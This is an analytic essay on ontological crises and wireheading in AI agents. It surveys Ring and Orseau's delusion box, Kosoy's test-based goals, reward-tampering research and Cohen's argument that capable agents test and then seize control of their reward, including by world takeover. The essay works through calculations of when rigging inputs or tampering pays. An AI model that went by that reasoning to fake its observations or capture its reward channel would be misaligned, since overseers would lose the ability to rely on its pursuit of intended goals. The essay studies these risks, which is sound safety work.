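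Letting the agent believe in quantum mechanics wouldn't help if its utility function still counted only diamonds made of classical carbon. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent is 99.9% sure the universe is quantum, and that its utility function gives every quantum universe a score of 0. Plan A would make a thousand real diamonds if the universe is quantum and one classical diamond if it isn't. Plan B would make none if the universe is quantum and two if it isn't. Plan A has an expected utility of 0.999 × 0 + 0.001 × 1 = 0.001 and plan B has 0.002, so the agent chooses B based entirely on a possibility it considers almost certainly false.

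In both versions the goal has failed from the designers' point of view, but the agent hasn't switched to a goal about its percepts. It still pursues a goal about the world, although the world it has in mind doesn't exist.

Other agents would stop working. For example, a household robot that collects loose change might have a utility function that expects a list of objects with their shapes and colours. If a prankster replaces its world model with one based on particle physics, the function receives an input it can't process and the program crashes. According to the entry on ontological crises on the Alignment Forum, a site for research on AI alignment, an AI that can't comprehend the world is no threat, and the greater concern is an AI whose preferences change without anyone noticing until something goes wrong.

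An agent may also drop a goal because the thing it values is no longer fundamental in its world model. An agent that valued warmth might learn that there are only moving particles, conclude that warmth doesn't exist and stop caring about it. This would be a mistake, since warm rooms still differ from cold ones in how their particles move. The problem is more serious if the thing really doesn't exist. *Science-informed normativity* (2022), an essay on how values change as people's understanding improves, describes how people explained fire and disease first by spirits and curses, later by phlogiston and miasmas, and now by oxidation and bacteria. Redefining phlogiston would not be enough to repair a goal of removing it from a building.

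These cases can be hard to tell apart. In the AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), Armstrong, who works on extending an AI's concepts to new situations, argues that the ancient Greek elements of air and fire have no real successor in modern science, although the prediction that a rock thrown into a pond will sink survived. The host, Daniel Filan, replies that he still talks about air and fire, and that people mostly agree on which everyday stuff is which. Armstrong then asks whether the gas on another planet is air. Filan's answer is good enough for someone whose goal is to have fresh air in the bedroom, but someone whose goal is to fill the galaxy with air would need an answer to Armstrong's question.

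### Too many translations

A concept may also have several good successors. In Armstrong's example, the ordinary idea that today is hot led both to the physicist's definition of temperature, the rate at which energy changes with entropy, and to the study of how hot people feel. An agent told to keep people at a comfortable temperature before the two were distinguished could use either concept. If it used the physicist's, it might heat a room to the right number of degrees while the people in it shivered with fever.

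*Science-informed normativity* describes two people who make sacrifices to avoid coercing anyone. Both come to see a person as a collection of parts that want different things. One continues to care only about coercing others. The other decides that using guilt to force oneself to work is also coercion, and stops doing it. Neither seems to have made an error, even though they started with almost the same value and learned the same thing.

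The essay also gives an example of values moving closer together. An egoist cares only about his own pleasure, and a utilitarian cares about everyone's. Both then accept the philosopher Derek Parfit's argument that being the same person over time is a matter of degree. Little changes for the utilitarian, but the egoist can no longer pick out a single future self, so he reasonably begins to care somewhat about people who are partly him.

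The argument for drift works only if changes of ontology make many different goals converge, and converge on the reward signal in particular. The coercion example counts against convergence. The egoist's case fits convergence, but not on the reward signal, because he ends up caring about more people than before.

When several translations of a goal seem reasonable, an agent could try to satisfy all of them to some extent. Armstrong suggests giving each one diminishing returns, for example by adding up logarithms. Suppose an agent divides 10 units of resources between two translations, using x units for one and 10 − x for the other. The plain sum x + (10 − x) is 10 for every split, so an agent maximizing it has no reason to avoid neglecting one translation completely. The sum log x + log(10 − x) is highest at x = 5 and falls without limit as either share approaches zero.

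Armstrong calls this more of a placeholder than a full method. It fails when two readings are exact opposites. Filan gives the example of someone who wants a high bank balance. On a second reading of that wish, the person wants a low balance once the Bitcoin blockchain reaches a certain length, and no compromise could satisfy both readings. Armstrong would ignore the second reading unless the person's behaviour gave some evidence for it, just as scientists ignore the theory that gravity will reverse next Tuesday.

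### Why failure may be rare

New theories tend to come with a way to translate the old ones. In Newtonian mechanics, two speeds u and v add up to u + v. Special relativity replaced this with (u + v)/(1 + uv/c²), where c is the speed of light. For two cars driving towards each other at 30 metres per second each, the correction is about one part in 100 trillion. An agent with a goal about road safety could adopt relativity and keep pursuing that goal as before.

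A successful theory has to fit the observations that supported the one it replaces, so some translation of this kind is usually available. Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* calls this requirement "saving the phenomena". Astronomers who put the Sun at the centre still had to explain why it seems to rise every morning. The article proposes a similar principle for moral philosophy, that people's values should by default survive a new theory. This default gives designers something to aim for, but they would still need a procedure that achieves it.

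New data can also narrow down the possible translations. Armstrong describes an image classifier that sees only pictures of a zero above another zero, labelled "zero", and a one above another one, labelled "one". Hundreds of rules fit, because every curve of either digit predicts the label. If the classifier then sees many unlabelled pictures of a zero above a one, it can reduce the candidates to two, with the label following either the top digit or the bottom one. Choosing between those two takes further evidence or a decision about what the labels were for.

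A goal defined in high-level terms, like the one about teacups, can also survive a change at a lower level of the model. Engineers think about wings when they study how a plane flies and about atoms when they study the metal in the wings. Armstrong has a mathematical scheme for comparing levels, in which an agent translates one model's predictions into the terms of another and checks how well they match. If a gas has a single kind of atom, a model of bouncing atoms reproduces the ideal gas law, so the agent has only refined its picture. If it has several kinds, the predictions may differ slightly, and the agent has also found an error in the old law. Armstrong says the scheme can express any change of ontology, but he doubts whether it is useful except as an aid to thinking.

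In people, most goals seem to survive a change of ontology. Physics students rarely change their taste in art or leave their partners after a course on quantum mechanics, although it changes their ontology far more than learning that a corridor has an extra cell. A commenter on the LessWrong post *which values are stable under ontology* points out that people kept valuing each other after concluding that humans are collections of atoms without immortal souls, though they redefined what they valued.

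This evidence is weaker than it looks. The students probably kept their everyday picture of people and objects and learned when to use the new equations, rather than translating their goals into quantum mechanics. That is a good reason to give an agent a model with several levels, but it doesn't show that an agent could rebind its goals if it replaced its everyday picture. As for souls, another commenter replies that the medieval believers weren't persuaded, but died and were replaced by later generations with a different idea of what a human is.

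### Faith and edge cases

LessWrong's *Ontological crisis* gives loss of faith in God as a clear human example. Someone who loses their faith can suddenly find their old motivations obsolete or even senseless, and has to rebuild their preferences to fit a new view of the world.

Commenters on *which values are stable under ontology* disagree about whether such a person's values really change. One compares the believer to a child who looks forward to a cake, then learns that his mother was too busy to bake it. The child is disappointed but still values cake. Another commenter answers that cake is good to the child whether or not there is one, whereas many believers think that things are good because God exists. If there is no God, they have lost their reason for valuing everything else. The cake comparison probably fits some believers and not others, depending on whether their other values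 relied on God's existence.

Losing faith and learning quantum mechanics suggest that the effect of a change in ontology on a goal depends on whether the goal relied on the part that changed, and that the size of the change is a poor guide. Someone who stops believing in God still believes in mostly the same kinds of things, such as people and objects, yet the loss can upset their whole life. Quantum mechanics replaces almost everything at the bottom level but leaves most people's lives unchanged.

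The same discussion includes a case that slightly resembles drift towards a signal. The commenter with the cake suggests that some believers may really have valued a sense of spiritual purpose, and that after losing their faith they would pursue that feeling directly. But on this account they had wanted the feeling all along, so their goal stayed the same and only their way of pursuing it changed.

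Rebinding can also require a value judgement that no fact settles. Suppose people restate the concept of a person in terms of brain regions and mental abilities. Chimpanzees have many of the same brain regions as humans, but a smaller frontal cortex and no language with nested sentences. Any precise definition will either include or exclude chimpanzees, so choosing one means deciding how much to care about them. Armstrong thinks human rights were fairly easy to extend to everyone because there is a clear gap between humans and other animals. Some of the fiercest disputes concern embryos and fetuses, where the boundary is less clear. If Neanderthals still lived in large numbers, the concept of a person would be harder to apply.

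Edge cases are rare in ordinary life, but an agent that maximises something can make them the usual case. If a material that is easy to make barely counts as diamond under the new definition, a diamond maximiser will make enormous amounts of it. The agent could ask its programmers whenever a definition is unclear, but it would have to recognise them first. If its old model described them as made of classical atoms, it might have trouble finding them in its new model.

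### Matching a description to the model

De Blanc translates the goal from the old model into the new one. Hibbard's specifications don't depend on the old model, so the agent can apply them to each new model it learns. The specifications might include text, pictures, sounds or tables of numbers. For example, designers might specify a particular person by name and address, a physical description and some photographs.

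Hibbard gives a small example in which an agent observes two true-or-false variables and its utility is 1 whenever its action matches "the environment variable that is not observed". At first the agent doesn't know what that variable is. During a training period, its only aim is to learn a good model, and it finds that its observations usually repeat every seven steps. Two true-or-false variables have only four combinations, too few to track seven steps, but three have eight. The simplest model therefore has three variables, and the one the agent doesn't observe is the one its utility refers to. After training, the agent switches to maximizing that utility.

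The agent can also overwrite its own observations. Hibbard proves that it won't, because it needs accurate observations to work out the hidden variable. At each step the pattern has a 1% chance of breaking, so an agent that overwrote its observations would gradually lose track of the variable. He notes that the incentive to keep observations accurate would disappear in a fully predictable world, where an agent with an accurate model no longer needs to observe.

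The design depends on the specification fitting exactly one structure. If further learning convinced the agent that there were two hidden variables, "the variable that is not observed" would be ambiguous. If there turned out to be none, the specification would fit nothing. Hibbard says an agent in this position may fail, or may keep learning to look for a match. He expects human designers to know enough about the physical world to avoid the problem, but leaves the matching to existing methods for recognising people and objects. Those methods identify things by their resemblance to known examples, which is least reliable when an agent's new concepts are very different from its old ones.

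Failing and searching are both different from pursuing reward. An agent with no match would pursue reward only if its designers had added that as a fallback or some learning process had given it that goal. Hibbard considers reward as an option for designers who know nothing about the environment and so can't write a specification. He objects that a reward signal which accurately guides the agent already contains a lot of knowledge about the environment. Designers who can't describe what they want in the world would find it just as hard to choose a good function of the agent's observations.

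## Must a goal defined on observations lead to wireheading?

If an agent's goal is a function of its observations, the world affects how well it meets that goal only through its input. An agent that can rewrite its input may therefore have no reason to do anything else. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) consider four agents that can each use a "delusion box" to alter what they observe. They argue that three of the agents will use the box constantly, but that the fourth, whose goal also depends only on its history, will mostly leave it alone.

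### Four agents and a box

The box sits between the world and the agent. In each cycle, the agent's action consists of an ordinary action on the world and a small program for the box. The world sends an observation, the box runs the program on it, and the agent receives the result. At first the box passes everything through unchanged. The agent can use the box without penalty, and nothing in the world can read the program.

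All four agents predict with a weighted mixture of programs, as AIXI does. They differ in the utility u they assign to a history h and in which future cycles they count.

```
Reward-maximising:   u(h) = latest reward, from 0 to 1       next m cycles count equally
Goal-seeking:        u(h) = 1 when the observations meet     each cycle of delay
                     the goal (once at most), else 0         halves the value
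Prediction-seeking:  u(h) = 1 for a correct prediction       next m cycles count equally
                     of the next input, else 0
Knowledge-seeking:   u(h) = −ρ(h)                            only the cycle m steps ahead
```

Here ρ(h) is the total weight of the programs that would have produced h. The knowledge-seeker acts to obtain a history that few programs could have produced, because such a history rules out many hypotheses.

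In an invented example, an agent is sure it has a box but has four equally likely hypotheses about the world behind the box. The hypotheses predict that the next two observations will be 00, 01, 10 and 11, respectively. The agent can watch the world or set the box to show 1 both times.

| Agent | Watch the world | Set the box to show 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-maximising (each observation is a reward) | 1 | 2 |
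| Goal-seeking (goal: see two 1s in a row; delay ignored) | 1/4 | 1 |
| Prediction-seeking | 1 | 2 |
| Knowledge-seeking | −1/4 | −1 |

The knowledge-seeker is left with one hypothesis, of weight 1/4, if it watches. With the rigged box, it keeps all four, because they all predicted that the box would show 1, 1.

Ring and Orseau also cover agents that aren't sure the box exists. Let P be the probability that it does, and r̄ the average reward the agent would get without using it. For a reward-maximiser, rigging the box is worth at least P, and leaving it alone is worth at most P·r̄ + (1 − P). The agent will therefore rig the box if P exceeds 1/(2 − r̄), and may do so at a lower P. This threshold is 2/3 if r̄ is 0.5, and about 0.91 if r̄ is 0.9.

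The goal-seeker's decision depends on how long the fake sequence and the real achievement take. If the fake takes 3 observations and the real achievement takes 10 steps, the agent will use the box once P exceeds 2^(3−10), which is less than 1%. If the real achievement is as quick as the fake, the threshold rises to 1 and the agent has no reason to cheat under this argument.

For the prediction-seeker, the argument relies on a result that a good predictor makes roughly −log ρ(q) mistakes while learning an environment q with weight ρ(q). Suppose the true environment has weight 2^(−100), and all environments with a box have a combined weight of 2^(−20). The agent makes about 20 mistakes before it learns that it has a box, and would make about 80 more while learning the rest of the world. It can avoid those 80 by making the box show something predictable.

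Hibbard points out that the arguments about these three agents look formal but are not complete proofs. Ring and Orseau themselves call them "arguments" for "statements". Their case for the knowledge-seeker is more tentative still. It concerns an agent that plans with full knowledge of its environment, and they expect a learning agent to behave similarly. They conclude only that the knowledge-seeker won't use the box consistently, so it might still try it occasionally.

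Strictly speaking, only the reward-maximiser has a reward signal to tamper with. Hibbard regards the box as a natural way to extend the idea of wireheading to agents without a reward signal.

### The knowledge-seeker

Like other goals defined on the history, the knowledge-seeker's goal stays well-defined through an ontology change, because every history still has a score. It is less stable than a reward-maximiser's goal, though. If the agent replaced its whole set of programs, the same history might get a different score, whereas a reward of 0.7 would still be 0.7.

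A goal that depends only on the agent's history can therefore be well-defined and give the agent no reason to rig a predictable box. Hibbard's later book, *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), states explicitly, however, that the argument may fail if the box can generate random observations. Suppose the box can toss a fair coin in every cycle. After ten tosses, any particular history has a probability of 2^(−10), which gives the agent a score of about −0.001. In the invented world above, watching could not raise the score above −1/4 if nothing uncertain happened after the first two observations, so the agent would score higher by filling its input with random observations.

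*AIXIjs* (2017), which describes browser simulations of AIXI-like agents, includes an experiment of this kind. Each agent starts next to a tile that emits random percepts. The agents that maximise −ρ(h) and −log ρ(h) stop exploring and watch the tile, while a third agent, which seeks information, ignores it and explores normally.

*Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017) explains the difference. A percept can be improbable because the agent doesn't know which hypothesis is true, or because the true hypothesis itself involves chance. The score −ρ(h) does not distinguish between these causes. In a deterministic world, only the agent's ignorance can make a percept improbable, so seeking improbable percepts amounts to seeking knowledge. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) also finds that the two aims coincide in deterministic environments and that noise distracts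 the agent in stochastic ones.

The information-seeker comes from *Universal knowledge-seeking agents for stochastic environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013). Its score is the reduction in its uncertainty about which hypothesis is true. In the invented case, watching for two cycles lowers that uncertainty from 2 bits to 0, while constant 1s and coin tosses both leave it at 2 bits. Orseau and colleagues show that the agent doesn't mistake noise for information, and that it learns to predict even the consequences of actions it doesn't take.

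This repair makes the goal depend slightly more on the agent's world model. An agent can represent a fair coin as one hypothesis that involves chance, or as many hypotheses, one for each possible sequence of heads and tails. Both representations give the same predictions and the same −ρ(h). But a toss provides no information about which hypothesis is true if there is only one, and 1 bit if there is one for each sequence. An agent that switched representations would therefore change its mind about whether the coin was worth watching. An agent that keeps the same set of hypotheses doesn't have this problem.

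In another AIXIjs experiment, the only source of noise in the grid was also the only source of reward, a tile that gave one three times in four. The two noise-seeking agents found the tile, stayed there, and collected more reward than the reward-maximiser did. The thesis considers a bug in the planning software as an explanation, but finds it implausible and leaves the result as an open problem. Anyone watching these agents would probably have concluded that they wanted the reward, so behaviour can be a misleading guide to an agent's goal.

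Ring and Orseau suggest that a knowledge-seeker may be the most suitable design for a general AI, but Hibbard disagrees. A knowledge-seeker's goal is very specialised, so the agent is of little use to designers who want something else done, such as cleaning a floor. Although it avoids the delusion box, it may also take harmful actions in pursuit of knowledge.

### Goals that take account of actions

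Ring and Orseau's goal-seeker judges only its observations. But an agent's history also contains its actions, including every program it sent to the delusion box, so a goal defined on the whole history can withhold credit for observations that the agent faked. Hibbard gives a related reason why his own agent, which avoids overwriting its observations, doesn't contradict their results. The agent's utility depends on its actions as well as its observations, so it can reflect whether the agent has blinded itself.

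*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) turns this into a general result and illustrates it with a small game. An agent is supposed to gather diamonds, but it can visit a square that adds a fake diamond to its view, as if it had taped a picture to its camera lens. A reward function based only on the current view will reward the agent for fake diamonds, but one based on the whole history could reward it only if it goes up one square, then right, then stops, which is the best way to gather the real diamonds.

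More generally, if some fixed policy reliably performs a task, then some function of the history rewards only an agent that has followed that policy. The paper acknowledges that such a function would be useless in practice, because designers who knew the policy could program it directly. Designers would want a function that rewards success however the agent achieves it, which is much harder to write. Still, the result shows that a goal defined on percepts and actions doesn't have to reward tampering.

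### Goals about what a test would show

An agent can also care about something it rarely observes. Kosoy's *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* gives the example of Alice, who lives in Dominica and donates money to save someone in Africa from malaria. She may never see the result, but people could check it. Kosoy looks for a way to define such goals that works in every ontology and still lets an agent learn how to achieve them.

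The obvious approach is to assign rewards to the hidden states of a world model. Kosoy shows that an agent may then be unable to learn what to do, even if all its mistakes are reversible. In Kosoy's example, the agent has two hypotheses about which action leads to a reward of 1, and its observations are the same under both. If it starts out considering them equally likely, it will forever receive an average of half a point less per cycle than an agent that knew which was true. Kosoy compares such a goal to caring about a deity whose existence has no observable effects.

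The solution is to define states by their observable consequences. Kosoy's "instrumental state" specifies how likely each observation is after each action, and which instrumental state comes next. Two situations count as the same state if every possible course of action would lead to the same observations with the same probabilities.

A reward function then assigns a number to each instrumental state. It must be continuous, and the reward of a mixture of states must be the weighted average of their rewards. For example, if no experiment could distinguish a state from a lottery with a 30% chance of state A and a 70% chance of state B, that state's reward must be 0.3 times A's plus 0.7 times B's.

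Kosoy imagines an agent that makes paperclips inside a closed box by pulling levers on the outside. If it opens a shutter, it can see what it has made, but the machinery then moves chaotically and ruins the work. The agent therefore has to keep the shutter closed most of the time. Its reward could be the probability that it would see a paperclip if it opened the shutter now.

The post proves that for every reward function of this kind, there is an experiment that is certain to end and whose score equals, on average, the reward of the state in which it began. In the paperclip case, the agent opens the shutter and scores 1 if it sees a paperclip and 0 if it doesn't. Conversely, any experiment that is certain to end and has a bounded score defines such a reward function.

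A second theorem bounds how much an agent loses by having to learn about its environment instead of knowing it from the start. The agent alternates between pursuing reward and stopping to run the experiment. The theorem assumes that no mistake is irreversible, that experiments don't take too long on average, and that the agent can see which state it is in but may not know what that state means. For example, a robot sorting gold and silver balls by weight can see which is which but has to run an experiment to find out which metal is heavier.

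These goals still apply after any ontology change that leaves the possible actions and observations the same. A new model that predicts what the agent will observe after each action also determines which instrumental state each of its own states corresponds to. Designers who define a goal this way from the start therefore avoid de Blanc's problem. But if they start with a goal about classical atoms, they still have to extend it to states that the classical model can't describe. Kosoy suggests looking for the simplest extension and leaves the details to future research.

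The post doesn't discuss whether such an agent would deceive its own sensors, but the definition partly settles it. The reward depends on what a fixed test would show, and the agent doesn't choose the test's actions. If the test starts by switching off Ring and Orseau's box, the agent gains nothing from having rigged the box.

More lasting deception can still work. Suppose the paperclip box is empty, and compare an agent that just wants to see paperclips with two agents whose goals depend on tests. Each test starts with the agent putting down anything it is holding.

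| What the agent does | Goal: see paperclips | Test: open the shutter and look | Test: look, then reach in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds a photograph of paperclips up to its camera | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Fixes the photograph behind the window | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Permanently alters all its sensors to report paperclips | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A more thorough test makes deception harder, but no test can prevent the kind of deception in the last row. If no future action could reveal that the paperclips are fake, the agent is by definition in the same state as if they were real.

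An agent's own death has a similar effect. Kosoy describes a bodyguard robot that can stop an assassin's bullets only by sacrificing itself. If the robot's observations after death are always the same, every death is the same instrumental state and has the same reward, whether or not the person it guards survives.

### Goals inside and outside the agent

We can draw a boundary between an agent's internal states and its environment. Observations come in across it, and actions go out. A goal can concern any of these four things, or several at once.

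An agent with a goal about its observations could satisfy it by building a virtual reality. An agent with a goal about its internal state, such as a feeling of pleasure, could do the same or could rewire itself. The first agent would normally have no reason to rewire itself. People call both strategies wireheading. Neither would help an agent that only wants to twitch, or one that cares about paperclips in the environment, although a false observation could still fool the paperclip agent.

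A goal about an internal state may be especially vulnerable to changes in the world model. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* considers reward functions that read the agent's beliefs directly. One model might represent 90% confidence in state 1 over state 2 as (0.9, 0.1), while a retrained model might represent the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function that reads the first number would then encourage the opposite behaviour.

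An agent that foresaw this might try to avoid learning, keeping its old model to protect its goal. The paper shows that designers can remove this incentive by making the agent plan as if its current model will choose all its future actions. Even then, the reward function has to interpret the agent's beliefs correctly. Something isn't necessarily a stable object for a goal just because it is inside the agent and close to its decisions.

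An observer often cannot tell from behaviour alone which kind of goal an agent has. Suppose Alice refuses to enter a perfect simulation. She may care about real people, or she may care only about her own observations and intensely dislike observing herself step into the simulator. Kosoy points out more generally that if rewards can depend on the whole history as well as the current state, then for any behaviour and any set of prior beliefs, some reward function makes that behaviour optimal. Knowing that an agent's goal depends on its history is therefore almost no help in predicting what the agent will do.

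### Cheap control of the input

The agents that use Ring and Orseau's box can all get a near-perfect input from it at any time. The reward-maximiser needs only a constant reward of 1, the goal-seeker a short fake sequence, and the prediction-seeker any regular pattern. A predictable box gives the knowledge-seeker nothing as good as the input it gets from the world, but a box that tosses coins does, so the knowledge-seeker then cheats too. Whether a goal leads to wireheading thus depends on both the goal and the inputs the agent can produce.

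Some goals about observations are hard to satisfy by faking the input. Suppose an agent wants to see two whole numbers, both greater than 1, whose product is a particular 1,000-digit number. The delusion box can display any digits, but the agent has to know which ones to display, so it would still have to factor the number. Controlling the input is therefore almost no help, even though the goal is entirely about observations and as well-defined as a reward-maximiser's.

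The amount of reward an agent gives up to gain control matters too. Ring and Orseau's agent gives up none to use its box, but suppose an agent with m cycles left needs k of them, without reward, to take over its reward channel. Rigging then yields a total reward of m − k and honest work yields m·r̄, where r̄ is the average honest reward per cycle, so the agent does better by rigging if k is less than m(1 − r̄). With 100 cycles left and an average honest reward of 0.9, the agent would rig the channel if that took fewer than 10 cycles. With 10,000 cycles left, it would do so if that took fewer than 1,000.

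An agent may also lose information when it fakes its input. A reward-maximiser can fix its reward at 1 and leave its other observations unchanged, but a goal-seeker or prediction-seeker has to overwrite its observations and loses the information in them. This loss matters if the agent can come to harm, and Ring and Orseau also consider environments that can rewrite the agent's code. They argue that, under certain conditions, the best plan for a reward-maximiser with a box is the same as the best plan for an agent that only wants to keep its code intact. A goal-seeker or prediction-seeker would have to choose between maintaining the illusion and watching for danger.

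*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* likewise finds that an agent has less incentive to tamper when it shares its observations with the reward function, because it needs those observations to act well. The incentive is stronger when the reward function has its own sensor. A reward signal with its own channel and a known maximum is therefore particularly easy to fake, even if the agent's ontology never changes.

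Learning can still lead a reward-maximiser to start wireheading without any change in its goal. Ring and Orseau's agent starts using the delusion box to alter its own observations once exploration has made it confident enough that the box exists.

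## Does revising a world model shift a learner's beliefs towards the signal?

Unlike Ring and Orseau's reward-maximiser, a learner that has to work out what its reward stands for can learn to change what it takes reward to be, as well as how it pursues reward. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* argues that a sufficiently capable learner of this kind will probably come to accept the signal hypothesis. The argument relies on an ambiguity in the agent's data and an experiment the agent can run, and it would work just as well if the agent's ontology never changed.

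### The box and the camera

On Hear This Idea, Cohen bases the argument on his example of a camera that reads a number off a magic box. The number, between 0 and 1, is always an accurate measure of how good the world is, so measurement error can't explain a bad outcome. The agent has to learn from experience how its actions affect the number.

Reward equals the number on the box under the world hypothesis and the number the camera records under the signal hypothesis. Nothing has ever come between the box and the camera, so both hypotheses fit past rewards equally well, as did the hypotheses about the camera, the wire and the memory cell.

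The agent can break the tie with a piece of paper. Suppose the box shows 0.3 and the agent holds a paper with 0.9 written on it in front of the camera. The camera reads 0.9, so the agent receives a reward of 0.9. According to an article on the news site The Conversation, the agent will then remember that its reward matched the camera, not the box, so it will give up the world hypothesis and focus on the number its camera reads.

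The test could only have come out this way, because every reward reaches the agent through its input and so always matches the reading there. Only the world hypothesis can fail a test of this kind.

### Six assumptions

Cohen lists six assumptions behind the argument.

1. A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from, at least as well as a person would. Cohen imagines an agent that plays each of a series of unfamiliar video games 50 times before moving on to the next. To do well, it has to work out quickly what each game rewards.
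2. The agent plans rationally when it is uncertain, so it sees the value of finding out.
3. It doesn't start out regarding the world hypothesis as far more plausible than the signal hypothesis.
4. Testing the hypotheses costs little.
5. The agent has enough possible actions that some plan would give it lasting control over its reward, which Cohen thinks would mean taking over the world.
6. It can beat less capable opponents, such as people, in any contest that it is possible to win.

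The fifth and sixth assumptions concern what the agent could do about its new belief. The shift in belief needs only the other four.

This example uses invented numbers to show when a test is worthwhile. Suppose honest work earns 0.6 per cycle whichever hypothesis is true. Controlling what the camera sees earns 1 per cycle if the signal hypothesis is true and nothing if it is false. A test takes one cycle and earns nothing. The agent gives the signal hypothesis probability p and has N cycles left.

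```
Work honestly throughout:         0.6 · N
Test, then do whatever pays best: (N − 1) · [p · 1 + (1 − p) · 0.6]
```

Testing is better if N is greater than 1 + 1.5/p. At odds of 8:1 in favour of the world hypothesis, p is 1/9, and testing is better if the agent has at least 15 cycles left. At odds of a billion to one, it would need about 1.5 billion cycles. An agent with a long future can therefore consider the signal hypothesis unlikely and still have good reason to test it. Cohen accepts that a sufficiently short-sighted agent wouldn't test it.

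### Does the test settle the question?

The agent might instead conclude from the 0.9 that a covered camera gives false readings, and that its designers still care about the number on the box. Similarly, someone who holds a match under a thermometer doesn't decide that they only ever cared about the mercury. This belief also fits the test result. The published abstract of *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* is suitably cautious, claiming only that the agent "may hypothesize" that sending the reward was what satisfied people.

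Cohen answers that the agent's algorithm is designed to treat whatever number the camera sees as reward and to choose actions that increase it. The test is decisive for an agent like this, which wants future rewards and is unsure only about what determines them, but less decisive for an agent that wants what the rewards were meant to indicate.

One of Cohen's hosts suggests that designers could hold up misleading papers themselves during training and tell the agent that these rewards don't count. Cohen replies that they would need some way of telling it, such as a button. The agent could then make a small addition to the signal hypothesis, so that reward is what the camera sees as long as nobody is pressing the button. But each such trick makes the signal hypothesis more complicated, and Cohen would like researchers to find out whether designers could make it so complicated that the agent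 never considers it.

Replacing reward with human examples doesn't remove the ambiguity. In inverse reinforcement learning, an agent watches what people do and infers what they were trying to achieve. Their actions have to reach the agent somehow, perhaps as recordings on its computer. The agent could therefore infer that they were trying to get human-like actions recorded on that computer, and then take control of the computer to keep such recordings coming. Cohen thinks an agent might find this hypothesis less plausible than the equivalent hypothesis about reward.

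### Chess players and general agents

Cohen thinks the third assumption would fail for a chess program. "I get reward when I win at chess" is a very simple hypothesis. The alternative is that a computer on a planet called Earth is simulating a chess game, and that reward comes when this computer records a win. The program would have little reason to consider such an elaborate hypothesis. It would also struggle to test this hypothesis, because it can affect the outside world only through its moves. Perhaps it could use unusual pawn moves to send a message to people watching the game.

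A general agent may have to understand computers and cameras anyway to do its job. Cohen points out that the signal hypothesis then takes little extra to represent, because the agent's world model already contains everything the hypothesis refers to. This is the closest he comes to the argument about drift, since it means that learning about the world can help the signal hypothesis even if the agent learns nothing new about reward.

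AIXI's way of weighting programs shows how this could happen. The lengths below are invented.

| World | What brings reward | Length | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only a chess game | Winning | 10 bits | 2^(−10) |
| Earth, with computers and cameras | Winning | 37 bits | 2^(−37) |
| Earth, with computers and cameras | The computer's record of a win | 40 bits | 2^(−40) |

At first, the odds against the signal hypothesis are about a billion to one, almost entirely because of the 10-bit program. Then a power cut interrupts a game, which couldn't happen in a world containing only chess. So the agent drops the 10-bit program, and the odds fall to 8 to 1. By the earlier calculation, testing the signal hypothesis would now be worthwhile with 15 cycles left, whereas before it would have required more than a billion.

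This is a real shift towards the signal, and even an ideal Bayesian learner would make it, but it is limited. The two remaining programs contain the same world and differ by only 3 bits, so further discoveries about that world won't move the odds below 8:1 unless they bear on reward. The agent also hasn't lost any concepts. It has added computers and cameras to its ontology, and it knows what winning at chess means as well as before.

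*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a similar change of mind in an AI that never had a chance to tamper with its reward during training. The AI receives rewards for satisfying many kinds of request. Once it understands how its computer works, it may "reconceptualize its past rewards" as coming from the reward mechanism. Each time it succeeded, the computer wrote a high value to a certain memory location, so the AI concludes that it only needs to write to that location itself. This would take a good understanding of computing and machine learning, because the AI has to predict the result of something it has never tried.

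The paper calls this the uniquely correct way for the AI to generalise. The past rewards alone don't support this claim, because "reward comes from doing what people ask" fits them equally well. The paper also argues that overwriting the memory location would bring far more reward, but that matters only to an AI that already wants reward, and whether training produces such an AI is a separate question.

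The paper also compares the AI to a bear. A trainer teaches a cub tricks by giving it fish, but once it is an adult grizzly, it realises it can just take the fish. Since the bear wanted fish all along, the comparison is a good illustration of a reward-maximiser that has found a better plan, but a poor one of an agent that changes its mind about what reward stands for.

### When a concept splits

A change in the world model can also create the ambiguity. On AXRP, Armstrong describes an AI that deals with pictures of people. The smiling people have "happy" written across them and the others have "sad", and these labels determine the AI's reward. At first, expression and text always match, so its model doesn't need to distinguish them. Then the AI learns to change the text and starts producing pictures of unsmiling people labelled "happy". Its new model has two features where the old one had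 one, and its past rewards could have been for either.

A proposed experiment with a simulated robot has the same structure. At first, the robot can't move or turn its head, and it gets a reward for using a laser to shift black cubes to the bottom right of its field of view. The designers then let it walk around, but give it no more information about reward. It could keep putting cubes in the same place, or turn its head until the cubes appear at the bottom right.

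In both cases, the change shifts the agent's beliefs towards the signal hypothesis because they did not previously represent it separately. This shift happens only once and leaves the signal hypothesis as one candidate among others. The agent's beliefs would keep drifting towards it only if further revisions also favoured it.

Revising a world model might shift a learner's beliefs towards the signal by splitting the world hypothesis, since a goal can have several reasonable translations into a new ontology. No published source seems to have worked out how this would change the odds, so the following example is new and uses invented numbers.

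Suppose an agent has received rewards for making diamonds. It favors the hypothesis that reward tracks the amount of diamond (the world hypothesis) over the hypothesis that reward tracks the reading at its input (the signal hypothesis) by 8:1. It then revises its ontology twice. Each time, "diamond" has four equally good translations, so each version of the world hypothesis splits into four that share its probability equally, while the signal hypothesis does not split.

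| | At first | After one revision | After two revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of world hypotheses | 1 | 4 | 16 |
| Probability of each | 8/9 | 2/9 | 1/18 |
| Probability of all of them together | 8/9 | 8/9 | 8/9 |
| Probability of the signal hypothesis | 1/9 | 1/9 | 1/9 |
| Odds of one world hypothesis against the signal | 8:1 | 2:1 | 1:2 |

Together, the sixteen world hypotheses are still favoured 8:1 over the signal hypothesis, because splitting a hypothesis provides no evidence against it. But each one is now half as probable as the signal hypothesis.

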